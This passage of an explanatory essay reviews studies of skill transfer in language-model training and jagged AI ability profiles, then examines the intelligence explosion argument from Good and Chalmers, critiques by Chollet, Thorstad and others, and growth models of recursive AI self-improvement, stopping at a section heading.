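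Of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four, and each got worse on the rest. On eight of the 14, one model improved and the other got worse. Gemma also gained much less in mathematics, so it had less improvement that could transfer to other skills.

Some of the apparent transfer may have come from learning how to take the test. Both teams started with a version of Qwen that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Huan and colleagues found that it scored 10.7 per cent on the planning benchmark before the mathematics training and 65.4 per cent after it, a gain of 55 points. Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured 54.3 per cent before and 66.1 per cent after, a gain of 12 points. The scores after training are almost the same, so most of the gain that Huan and colleagues found probably reflects how they tested the original model.

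Training in mathematics raised Qwen's score for following instructions very slightly in Huan and colleagues' experiment, but lowered it by nearly seven points in the experiment by Cheng, Huang and colleagues.

Imitation again did more damage than reinforcement. After imitating mathematics solutions, Gemma got worse on all 14 other benchmarks. Both models scored zero on a set of science questions, down from 42 and 37 per cent. They had probably stopped giving answers in a form that the marking program could accept, since it's hard to believe that they had lost all their knowledge of science.

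### Why some skills transfer and others suffer

Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model uses. They compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 per cent of the answers after training used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at that question, though more attempts might have produced it.

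Suppose a model tries algebra on half of all problems and a step-by-step search on the other half. It succeeds whenever the strategy suits the problem and fails otherwise. Mathematics training rewards algebra, so the model starts using it 90 per cent of the time. Its success rate then rises from 50 to 90 per cent on a science task that needs algebra, but falls from 50 to 10 per cent on a planning task that needs search. The same change in habit can help or hurt, depending on which strategy the other task needs. Thorndike and Woodworth likewise found that practice on one task could make people better or worse at a similar one.

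Training can also make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. In the same experiment, training roughly doubled Qwen's success rate on a single attempt at the AIME 2024 problems. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 90 per cent at least once and the trained model 83 per cent, a difference of only two of the 30 problems. Some training does seem to let a model solve new problems, though. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent.

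### Transfer in one direction

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained copies of a model, each on 3,000 examples from one of six areas, and tested every copy on all six. The copies improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on another area. They improved at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and reading tables mainly when trained on those tasks. The pattern was similar in a small model and in another more than four times its size.

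The researchers think this happened because the models had already been trained on a great deal of text about mathematics, programming and science, so practice in almost any kind of reasoning helped them use that knowledge. The models had probably seen far fewer logic puzzles, so they had to learn the necessary skills by training on the puzzles themselves. Training in other areas also helped less on harder tasks than on easier ones.

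Models trained in one area sometimes failed almost completely in another. Two small models that other teams had trained on mathematics scored 1 per cent or less on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver combines clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. A model of the same size that Cheng, Hao and colleagues had trained on all six areas scored 39 per cent.

Training on puzzles can help with mathematics, however. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) gave a small model further training on logic puzzles, with no mathematics problems. The share of hard mathematics problems it could solve given repeated attempts rose from 16 to 36 per cent. Training it first to imitate puzzle solutions added seven points, and ordinary reinforcement learning then added six. The rest came from changes to the method to keep the model's reasoning varied.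 The researchers think the puzzles taught the model basic reasoning steps, such as computing something and then checking it, which also work in mathematics.

These two experiments used different models and methods, so they aren't a controlled comparison, but together they suggest that puzzles can improve mathematics more than mathematics improves puzzle-solving. A correlation can't reveal this difference because it is the same in both directions. The g loadings in the mutualism simulations had the same limitation.

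Even within one subject, the choice of training problems can affect how well a model does in another. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained one copy of a model only on harder mathematics problems and another on a mixture of easy and hard ones. The first copy scored higher on competition mathematics (21.7 per cent against 15.8) but lower on a simple programming benchmark (73.1 per cent against 82.3).

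### How this compares with training people

In people, far transfer from brain training is close to zero. In AI models, mathematics training has raised programming scores by several percentage points, and puzzle training has produced a large gain in mathematics. We can't compare the sizes of these effects directly, because the human results are in standard deviations and the AI results in percentage points. But training a language model in one skill can clearly improve or worsen others.

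One possible reason is the amount of practice. In the experiment by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, each model produced about 1.6 million answers to mathematics problems, while Jaeggi's most trained group practised for about eight hours. AI training also adjusts weights that the model uses for every subject, so a change that improves mathematics can easily affect programming too. Human brains also change with practice, but learning algebra doesn't usually make a person much worse at following instructions.

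AI experiments also avoid several problems with human ones. Both copies start out identical, whereas groups of people may differ in ability or motivation. Taking one test also doesn't make a model better at the next, because its weights stay fixed during testing. But results vary so much between models that one or two starting models are a small sample, like one or two people in a human study.

Transfer may matter less to developers than being able to train a model on many areas at once. Cheng, Hao and colleagues combined their six sets of 3,000 examples and trained a single model on all 18,000. It did about as well in each area as a model trained only on that area, and sometimes better. This is more like schooling than brain training, since pupils also practise many subjects.

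A company can therefore produce a model that is better at everything without any single skill causing the others to improve. But this kind of training needs problems whose answers a program can check. Such problems are common in mathematics and programming but much scarcer elsewhere, so broad training is likely to improve some abilities faster than others.

### Uneven abilities

Researchers often call AI ability "jagged", because the same model can be very good at one task and poor at another that seems easier. This is compatible with the strong general factor, because a weakness that all models share doesn't affect the correlation between skills. Suppose three models score 30, 60 and 90 on programming and 5, 10 and 15 on picture puzzles. Each model is far better at programming, yet the two sets of scores correlate perfectly.

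Researchers can measure the unevenness by comparing models with people. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) adapted human tests of ten broad abilities, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a well-educated adult would score 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
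| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on the spot | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and sound | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| *Total* | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in about two years, but three of the ten scores didn't change. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for learning something new and keeping it. Models have improved a lot since then, so the table doesn't describe today's best ones, but it does show that some abilities can improve very fast while others don't improve at all.

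The total also depends on how we combine the scores. Adding them lets strength in mathematics make up for a lack of memory. If we multiplied them, as process overlap theory does for the parts of a single test item, both models would score zero. Adding is reasonable for describing how much a model can do, but it could badly overestimate performance on a job that needs all of these abilities.

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that the unevenness comes from what the training data leave out. Text rarely records how people noticed a mistake or changed their minds. In one test, the researchers asked leading models from late 2025 to build a web page for practising simple chess endings. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code but often set up impossible chess positions, and didn't check them with the chess software they had already loaded. The researchers'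 explanation is plausible but hard to test, and they expected that newer models might not make this particular mistake.

They also found that the benchmarks companies publish with new models rarely test abilities such as monitoring one's own work or adapting when rules change. If they are right, the general factor in AI may look stronger than it would with a broader set of tests. The same would happen with people if every IQ subtest covered mathematics or programming.

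Models can rank differently even on closely related skills. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) counted how many distinct, sensible ideas 30 versions of 19 models could produce in answer to open-ended questions. Scores on general and scientific questions correlated at 0.76, so one set of scores accounted for about 58 per cent of the variance in the other. OpenAI's models did relatively better on the general questions and Anthropic's on the scientific ones.

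Mathur and colleagues also found that stronger models varied more from one question to the next. This is partly to be expected, because a model that averages 30 ideas has much more room to vary than one that averages three. Differences between subjects are better evidence of uneven ability. Among the five best models, one did well on the physics of materials but less well on nanoscience, while another was strongest on neuroscience and weaker on fundamental physics.

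## The intelligence explosion argument and its premises about intelligence

The idea that an AI system could repeatedly raise its own intelligence dates from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design an even better one. Good argued that the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left people far behind.

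Good wrongly expected such a machine by 2000, but his argument doesn't depend on the date. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out a more careful version, which many later critics address. Both men describe intelligence as something a machine can have more or less of. Evidence that human abilities rise and fall separately could therefore refute their argument, depending on which steps treat intelligence as one quantity.

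### The argument in four premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than any person, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He thinks people will build AI within centuries, and that AI+ and then AI++ will each follow within decades, unless a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest prevents it. His version and Good's together rest on four premises:

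1. People can build a machine that exceeds human ability.
2. Designing machines is one of the abilities in which it exceeds them.
3. A better designer makes a still better designer.
4. The process continues far enough to matter.

Chalmers argues that people can build such a machine. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should eventually be able to do it on purpose. They can then usually improve on their first success, as they do with most software. It would also be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the highest possible intelligence. None of these arguments relies on IQ research.

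Good's definition doesn't require an overall scale either. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) restates it formally, calling a machine superintelligent if it far surpasses every human in every intellectual domain. Examiners could test a machine in one domain at a time without calculating a total. The premise therefore doesn't depend on the summary claim (one number captures most of the differences in ability) or the single-cause claim (one capacity lies behind them). It also doesn't depend on the joint-improvement claim (raising one ability raises the rest), because developers could improve each ability separately. But the definition is very hard to meet, since a machine that beat everyone at everything except telling jokes would not qualify.

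Chalmers's AI+ is less demanding but depends on a measure that can rank people and machines together. This is a stronger assumption than the summary claim, which concerns differences within one group. A number might describe the differences between AI models well and still mislead us about how models compare with people, because a weakness that every model has doesn't show up in those differences. Chalmers adopts the measure as a simplifying assumption and later tries to do without it.

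The premise about design follows from Good's definition, since design is an intellectual activity. It doesn't follow from a high overall score, because a machine could earn one through languages, law and medicine and still be a poor engineer. Someone who starts from an overall score must therefore assume that the summary claim holds among machines and that design is one of the abilities it covers. Testing the machine on AI design would be simpler.

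Chalmers calls the idea that a better designer makes a still better one the "proportionality thesis", and he considers it his most crucial assumption. He formulates it as the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This differs from the joint-improvement claim, which is about abilities inside one mind. A machine could build a better successor without improving at anything itself, just as a coach can train runners who are faster than she ever was without getting any faster. The failure of memory training to improve people's reasoning is therefore not a direct objection to the proportionality thesis.

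Designing AI takes many skills, including programming, mathematics and judging which experiments are worth running. An AI's successor will be better at designing AI only if the skills that limit the work improve, whether together or one by one.

The process matters only if it runs for enough generations and improves abilities that people care about. A series of machines that got better only at designing machines like themselves would have little effect on science, war or anything else. At this step, the argument needs some form of the joint-improvement claim, or a substitute for it.

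### Percentages and scales

The proportionality thesis is about percentage differences in intelligence, which have no fixed meaning on the IQ scale because it has no natural zero. An IQ of 110 looks 10 per cent higher than an IQ of 100. If psychologists had instead set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, people with those IQs would score 567 and 500, a difference of 13 per cent.

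Very high IQs are not meaningful either. François Chollet, an AI researcher, mocks the prediction that future AI will have an IQ of 10,000. An IQ is a position among people, and a score of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the human average, so no population could be large enough to include someone with that score.

Chalmers acknowledges that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Suppose four generations of machines score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Each scores ten times as much as the last, which looks explosive. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the gains shrink from 100 per cent to 50 and then 33.

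He responds by limiting the argument to measures that fit our intuitive sense of intelligence. A firmer answer would describe what each machine can do, such as how long it takes to complete a particular research project. Time does have a zero, so we can say one machine works ten times as fast as another.

### An explosion without "intelligence"

Chalmers knew that many researchers doubt intelligence is a single thing, and he cites Flynn and Shalizi on the dispute. He therefore restates the argument using two more specific capacities. The first, such as programming ability, is self-amplifying, meaning that people can build a system with more of it than they have, and each improved system can build another with proportionately more. The second is something people care about, such as the ability to do science, and it has to correlate with the first.

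Suppose people have a design ability of 1 and can build a system with an ability of 1.1. That system is 10 per cent better at design, so it can build one with 1.21, which can build one with 1.33, and so on. Design ability passes 100 after 49 generations. Scientific ability may rise much more slowly. If a hundredfold rise in scientific ability requires a thousandfold rise in design ability, it will take 73 generations.

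Chalmers calls this second relationship "loose tracking", though his formal definition is stricter than the name suggests. Design ability loosely tracks scientific ability only if every level of scientific ability, however high, comes with some high enough level of design ability. An ability that hits a ceiling doesn't qualify. If some ability, such as storing long-term memories, stayed near zero however good the designers became, it would not take part in the explosion.

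He offers two ways to relax the requirement. First, the correlation need hold only within one type of system, since developers could choose to build that type. Second, design ability need only correlate with the ability to build happy systems, for example, rather than with happiness itself, because an unhappy designer may still know how to make others happy.

The argument largely doesn't need abilities to improve together in one mind, because a good designer can deliberately build the missing ones into another system. Developers already do a simple version of this when they train one model on mathematics, puzzles and programming at once. But someone has to know how to add each ability, and Chalmers accepts that how closely different capacities correlate is "a substantive open question". He also warns that correlations found in people may not hold in artificial systems.

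The restated argument thus doesn't need the summary claim or the single-cause claim. It still needs self-amplification, which the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected could fail through diminishing returns. If a 10 per cent improvement leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on, the machines never get more than about 21 per cent beyond the starting point. Chalmers replied that he had defined each new generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. That answers the formal point but leaves open whether each machine could build such a successor.

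### Chollet on brains and their surroundings

Chollet made a broader objection in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, responded point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argues that intelligence depends on the body and environment as well as the brain. A human brain in the body of an octopus might never learn to control eight arms. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have heard a language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He concludes that nobody can raise a system's intelligence indefinitely by tuning its brain, just as speeding up a conveyor belt doesn't speed up a whole factory. In his view, the mind, its senses and its environment have to develop together.

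The Flynn effect supports part of this. Scores rose within families in Norway, so surroundings can change how well people do on mental tests. But a better brain might still help in the same surroundings. A chimpanzee raised in a human home would still not learn calculus. Chalmers adds that if bodies and cultures are essential, developers can give an AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems.

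Chollet also denies that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when we average over every possible problem. MIRI replies that most of those problems have no pattern to learn, while the world we live in has many. It compares three ways of predicting a coin:

- Always give heads a 73 per cent chance. This is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others.
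- Use Laplace's rule, in which the chance of heads is (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2). After four heads in a row, it gives tails a one in six chance. It soon adapts to any coin with a fixed bias.
- Ask a person, who will also notice if the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads.

A person can handle nearly everything that Laplace's rule can and more, so we can call the person more general without choosing weights. This answers the claim that generality is meaningless. But we can't use the same method to rank two systems with quite different strengths, such as a language model and a self-driving car.

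Chollet argues that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional control over the world, so something other than brainpower must be holding them back. MIRI answers that all human brains have almost the same design, so the differences between people can't show what a different design could do. Humans can build rockets even though the cleverest chimpanzee can't. Similarly, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reinvented the strategy of the board game Go and beat the best players after three days of playing against itself, which no human could have done alone.

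AlphaGo Zero shows that limits on humans don't always apply to machines. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play an enormous number of games in three days. An AI improving a drug or a robot would have to wait longer for feedback from the real world. MIRI accepts that any system needs some experience, but argues that Chollet hasn't shown that it needs a lot. Reasoning alone can't settle how much is needed, and the answer probably differs from subject to subject.

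In a later post, quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, it can't get much rounder. Towell agrees that intelligence isn't a scalar but thinks the rest of the comparison is mostly wrong. Even if Chollet is right, a machine could still get faster. Chalmers asks us to imagine a being that does in one second what hundreds of brilliant scientists on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Such a being would transform the world even if it were no "rounder" than those scientists.

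### Thorstad on what would grow

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea. He objects mainly to the claims about growth, but he asks for a definition of intelligence when those claims become very large. The best computer chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. He argues that anyone who believes this should explain what sort of intelligence they mean and why more of it would make a machine better at design.

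Thorstad thinks intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear progress.

But whether progress is linear also depends on the scale. In chess ratings, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains 400 points multiplies its odds against any given opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning, and neither description is more correct than the other. The two sides can't settle whether progress is explosive until they say what the extra points let a machine do.

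His argument is stronger when he asks for evidence that growth would continue. World population grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead. Average IQ also rose steadily for decades before it stalled or fell in several countries. The causes were different, so we can't use either case to predict when AI progress will slow, but both show that a trend's long duration is weak evidence that it will continue for much longer.

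Chalmers's main support for proportionality is that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example is Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad points out that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also notes that Turing probably had contemporaries who were more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. And it isn't obvious that the difference in design ability was small, since judging its size would require a scale that Chalmers doesn't provide.

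These criticisms leave little evidence for the proportionality thesis, but they don't show that it is false. The thesis also needn't hold forever to have important effects. If each generation improved design ability by 10 per cent, eight generations would double it, and a machine twice as good as people at AI research could matter a great deal. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not stop research from going modestly beyond current knowledge. His case is strongest against the prospect of machines many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

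### Arbitrary weights

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the most direct argument against treating intelligence as a single quantity. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. To turn that into one number, we would have to list the goals and environments and weight each one. They argue that any such choice is arbitrary, because other weights would be just as reasonable and give very different results.

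Here is an invented example with scores out of 10.

| | Mathematics | Writing | Learning on the job | Average, equal weights | Average, learning counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6.33 | 6.75 |
| Machine A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 6.67 | 5.25 |
| Machine B | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9.33 | 9.25 |

Machine A is more intelligent than the person if the three abilities count equally, and less intelligent if learning counts twice. Nothing about the person or the machine determines which weights to use. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that forecasts of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on such a ranking. If we can't order systems from less to more intelligent, we can't draw a curve of intelligence rising exponentially over time.

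They call AI a "strange intelligence" and expect it to stay like Machine A, far better than people at some things and worse at others. They doubt that any AI will beat people at virtually everything. The argument about weights doesn't establish this forecast, and some of the support they offer is weak. They follow the psychologist Howard Gardner in describing human intellectual skills as poorly correlated, but the positive manifold is one of the best-established findings in psychology. Their point about weights would stand even if human abilities correlated perfectly, since a machine could still have a different mixture.

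The objection means that we often can't rank two systems, but we can still rank Machine B above the person. It is ahead on all three abilities, so it comes out ahead whatever weights we choose, as long as none is negative. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar judgement when they say that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible standard.

### Why size is a useful comparison

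An April Fools' Day parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), makes this point about size by pretending to prove that no machine can ever be larger than a human, though a lorry plainly is. It argues that largeness could mean height, weight, volume or some complicated combination, so "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning and any machine will be larger in some ways and smaller in others.

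Like Machine B, a lorry is ahead on every dimension. A lamp post, which Garfinkel and colleagues mention in a footnote, is more like Machine A, since it is taller than a person but much thinner. The parody shows that having many dimensions doesn't make a comparison impossible, but it can't show whether AI will be more like a lorry or a lamp post.

Different abilities may also be less tightly linked than different measures of size. If an engineer doubles a machine's height, width and length, geometry guarantees that its volume rises eightfold, and its weight rises with it. No similar law guarantees that getting better at mathematics means getting better at learning on the job.

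AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* uses the parody to defend forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It proposes that AI will count as AGI once nobody can find anything important that people still do better. The exact date may be as hard to identify as the day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee, but at some point it will have happened. It concedes that adult humans don't beat chimpanzees at everything, but chimpanzees depend on people for their survival because people are ahead in the abilities that decide who controls the world.

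The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped with the post, still disagrees in part. He expects even very capable AI systems to keep doing some things that look foolish and do harm their aims. They may learn to avoid situations that expose their weaknesses, as people switch on a light before entering a dark room, but a system attempting something very ambitious can't avoid all of them. He doesn't think this removes the danger from AI, but he expects events to be messier than most forecasts suggest.

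Being ahead on "every dimension that matters" is therefore only as clear as the list of those dimensions. That list may be long and hard to write for controlling the world, but it is shorter for an intelligence explosion, which depends on the skills involved in designing AI.

### The argument for a bundle of abilities

Some supporters say that they speak of intelligence as a single level only for convenience, and that the argument works almost as well for a list of abilities, or vector. Rewritten that way, it goes as follows:

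1. People can build a machine that is better than they are at every skill that AI design requires.
2. That machine can build a successor that is better still at all of those skills.
3. After enough repetitions, the machines can also do other things that matter to people, or build systems that can.

This version has three steps because a machine that is better at every skill AI design requires is also a better designer. No step refers to an overall level, so arbitrary weights are no longer a problem. The steps also don't require that one capacity underlie all the skills, or that practice at one skill improve another. A machine could improve its successor's programming with one change and its mathematics with a different one.

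The argument's logic still holds if intelligence is a list of skills rather than a single quantity, but each step is harder to establish. Evidence that machines can raise a single quantity would support the whole process, whereas with a list, supporters need evidence about every skill that could hold back the research. Suppose a successor is twice as good at writing code but no better at judging which experiments to run. Whether it is a better researcher depends on how much of the work is writing code and whether people or other machines can supply the missing judgement.

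The conclusion also becomes less dramatic, because a forecaster can no longer say that machines will be a thousand times more intelligent than people, only that they will be able to do certain things. That seems an improvement, since anyone deciding how to prepare for such machines needs to know what they could do. Easwaran notes that some prominent writers on AI already avoid the term AGI and talk about specific capabilities instead.

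### What human scores can tell us about machines

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the Flynn effect (the rise in IQ scores) and cultural progress would eventually make people superintelligent anyway, so an intelligence explosion would be nothing special. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that even a gain of 90 IQ points in 300 years would get people only to the level of AI+.

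Both overestimated the Flynn effect. The rise has stalled in several countries, and it never extended to every ability. If the trends among the Louisville children had continued for 300 years, people would have become extremely fast at copying symbols and gained moderately larger vocabularies, which is not what superintelligence usually means.

Schools, families, jobs and nutrition changed for whole populations in the twentieth century, but some abilities still rose more than others. Deliberate practice had even narrower effects, improving the trained task and similar ones but almost nothing else. A sceptic could conclude that if abilities don't rise together in people, whose scores on different tests correlate strongly, we shouldn't assume that they will in machines.

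Part of this lesson applies equally to machines, because correlations between abilities are as poor a guide to change in machines as in people. The strong general factor in AI benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a model that makes itself better at programming will also get better at biology.

The rest of the lesson applies much less well to AI, because training a person is very different from redesigning a machine. Exercises can't replace the basic design that human brains share, but AI developers can make a model larger, train it on different data or change how it learns. Extra computing power did raise the overall capability of the Llama models. Memory training probably never raised an underlying capacity, so it doesn't test the effects of changes like these.

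At a talk in Berkeley, Chalmers heard a good test of the comparison from a teacher. A "superteacher" would be someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". This argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would accept it.

Chalmers doubts that we could train a superteacher, or that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. He also suspects that the limits of the brain would eventually slow progress. The parody shows that an argument of Good's form needs evidence for proportionality. It also shows how machines differ from people, since a teacher can't enlarge a pupil's brain and, as MIRI points out, every child has to start learning from scratch, while developers can copy everything one model has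 learned into the next.

If Dickens and Flynn are right that ability and surroundings reinforce each other, something like a weak teaching explosion may have happened. But in the simplified version of their model, the gains eventually stop. A feedback loop can multiply a gain without producing an explosion, and the same could be true of machines.

The difference between humans and chimpanzees is probably a better guide than the difference between generations of humans, because it came from changes in the brain's design. Enormous gains in language, planning, tool-making and science followed, though the changes took millions of years to evolve and much of the gain came from culture. This suggests that redesign can improve many abilities together, which practice can't do. But redesign isn't guaranteed to do this, since GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4 at some abilities, and some training in mathematics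 made models worse at other subjects. Such direct evidence from AI models should count for more than any comparison with people.

IQ research therefore does not affect the premises that people can build machines that exceed human ability and that those machines could be better than people at designing AI. It also provides little evidence about whether a better designer would make a still better one, because no human study has involved anyone redesigning a mind. It does raise a problem for the version of that premise in which intelligence rises by a fixed percentage with each redesign, because human test scores have no scale on which such a percentage makes sense.

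Among the argument's premises, the human evidence weakens the one that the process will go far enough to matter. It gives reason to doubt that raising one ability will raise the others, or that a steady rise will last. A supporter can answer the first doubt by showing that AI systems can improve each important ability in their successors, or can find a change that improves many of them at once.

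## Self-improvement when abilities are many: growth, bottlenecks and current evidence

Restating Good's argument in terms of many abilities raises the question of what happens when only some of them improve. Simple growth models show how much depends on the slowest part of the work. Direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research has also been available since the autumn of 2026.

### Growth with a single number

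The simplest model treats intelligence as one number, *I*, and assumes that more intelligent machines improve themselves faster:

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*^*k*

The left side is the speed at which intelligence rises. The constant *c* sets the starting pace, and *k* sets how strongly the pace responds to intelligence. If *k* is 1, doubling intelligence doubles the speed of improvement, and growth is exponential, like compound interest. If *k* is below 1, doubling intelligence less than doubles the speed, so the yearly percentage gain shrinks. If *k* is above 1, the percentage gain grows, and the equation's value for intelligence becomes infinite on a particular date.

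In the table, all three machines start at 1 and are improving at a rate of 10 per cent a year.

| | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| After 9 years | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| After 9.9 years | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| After 10 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite |

Hardly anyone believes that a real machine would become infinitely intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, treats the date as a sign that something the equation leaves out must take over before then. A more practical difficulty is that the three machines are still fairly close after five years, so with rough measurements it would be hard to tell by then which column matched reality.

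The philosopher Nick Bostrom splits the speed of improvement into two parts in *Superintelligence* (2014):

speed of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort, from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the system does nearly all of its own design work, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, *k* is 1. If recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles, *k* is 2. If recalcitrance doubles each time intelligence doubles, it cancels out the extra effort, so *k* is 0 and intelligence rises by the same amount every year.

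The ratio is a useful reminder that a clever machine can still make slow progress if the remaining improvements are hard. But it uses a single level of skill for the machine and a single level of difficulty for the task. A machine that programs brilliantly but chooses experiments badly would supply a lot of effort towards some improvements and almost none towards others.

### Measuring research output

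Economists model the growth of technology without measuring anyone's intelligence, and several recent models of AI progress borrow their method. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

- *A* is the level of technology. In the AI version it is how much work a system gets out of a given amount of computing power.
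- *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is how productive it is.
- *λ* allows for duplication. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers working at once make less than twice as much progress.
- *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

If AI systems do the research, labour equals computing power multiplied by *A*, because a more efficient system can run more copies of itself. If computing power is fixed, the equation has the same form as the first one, with *k* equal to 1 + *λ* − *β*. Progress speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β* and fades if it is smaller.

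Suppose *λ* is 0.6. If *β* is 0.4, *k* is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling took a year, efficiency in the model would become infinite in under eight years. If *β* is 0.9, *k* is 0.7, and each doubling takes 23 per cent longer than the one before. The outcome depends on how much harder each new idea is to find than the previous one, which nobody can measure precisely.

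Measuring efficiency avoids having to weight mathematics against writing by assuming that the AI can already do research as well as a person. The model therefore begins after developers have supplied any missing abilities. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. This result may be a lower bound on what would happen, since the systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

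*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, measures "AI research effort" as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much as all the AI systems running at the time. It estimated that the computing power needed for a given quality of work was falling tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold. Together, these trends imply that AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, compared with less than 5 per cent for human research effort. Once AI matched human effort, total research effort would grow far faster than it does now.

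Measuring AI labor as a number of human researchers works well only when the AI and the humans have similar skills. A million copies of a model that can't judge ideas might replace many programmers without replacing one research director, and no single number of researchers describes what those copies can do.

### How short the loop can get

Equations like these treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. Someone has to design, train and test a new model before it can contribute to the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, however large the gains in each generation are. If every generation takes six months, only 20 of them fit into ten years.

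The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the extreme case in 1985. Suppose that AIs working as researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The AIs then run twice as fast on the new computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and all the rest finish within four years of the start.

Now suppose that nobody can build a new generation of computers in less than three months. The first four doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months, so after three years and nine months the computers are 16 times as fast. From then on, each doubling takes three months, so their speed multiplies by 16 every year. This growth is extremely fast, but it is still exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a pattern like this as quite plausible: exponential growth at human speed, a period of acceleration, exponential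 growth at machine speed, and eventually a plateau.

Some improvements also take much longer than others. A model can rewrite the software around it in seconds. Finding a better way to train a model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. The fast improvements affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would probably run out unless the slower ones advanced too. An agent that kept redesigning its own software tools while its underlying model stayed the same would be unlikely to improve very much.

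### When part of the work stays slow

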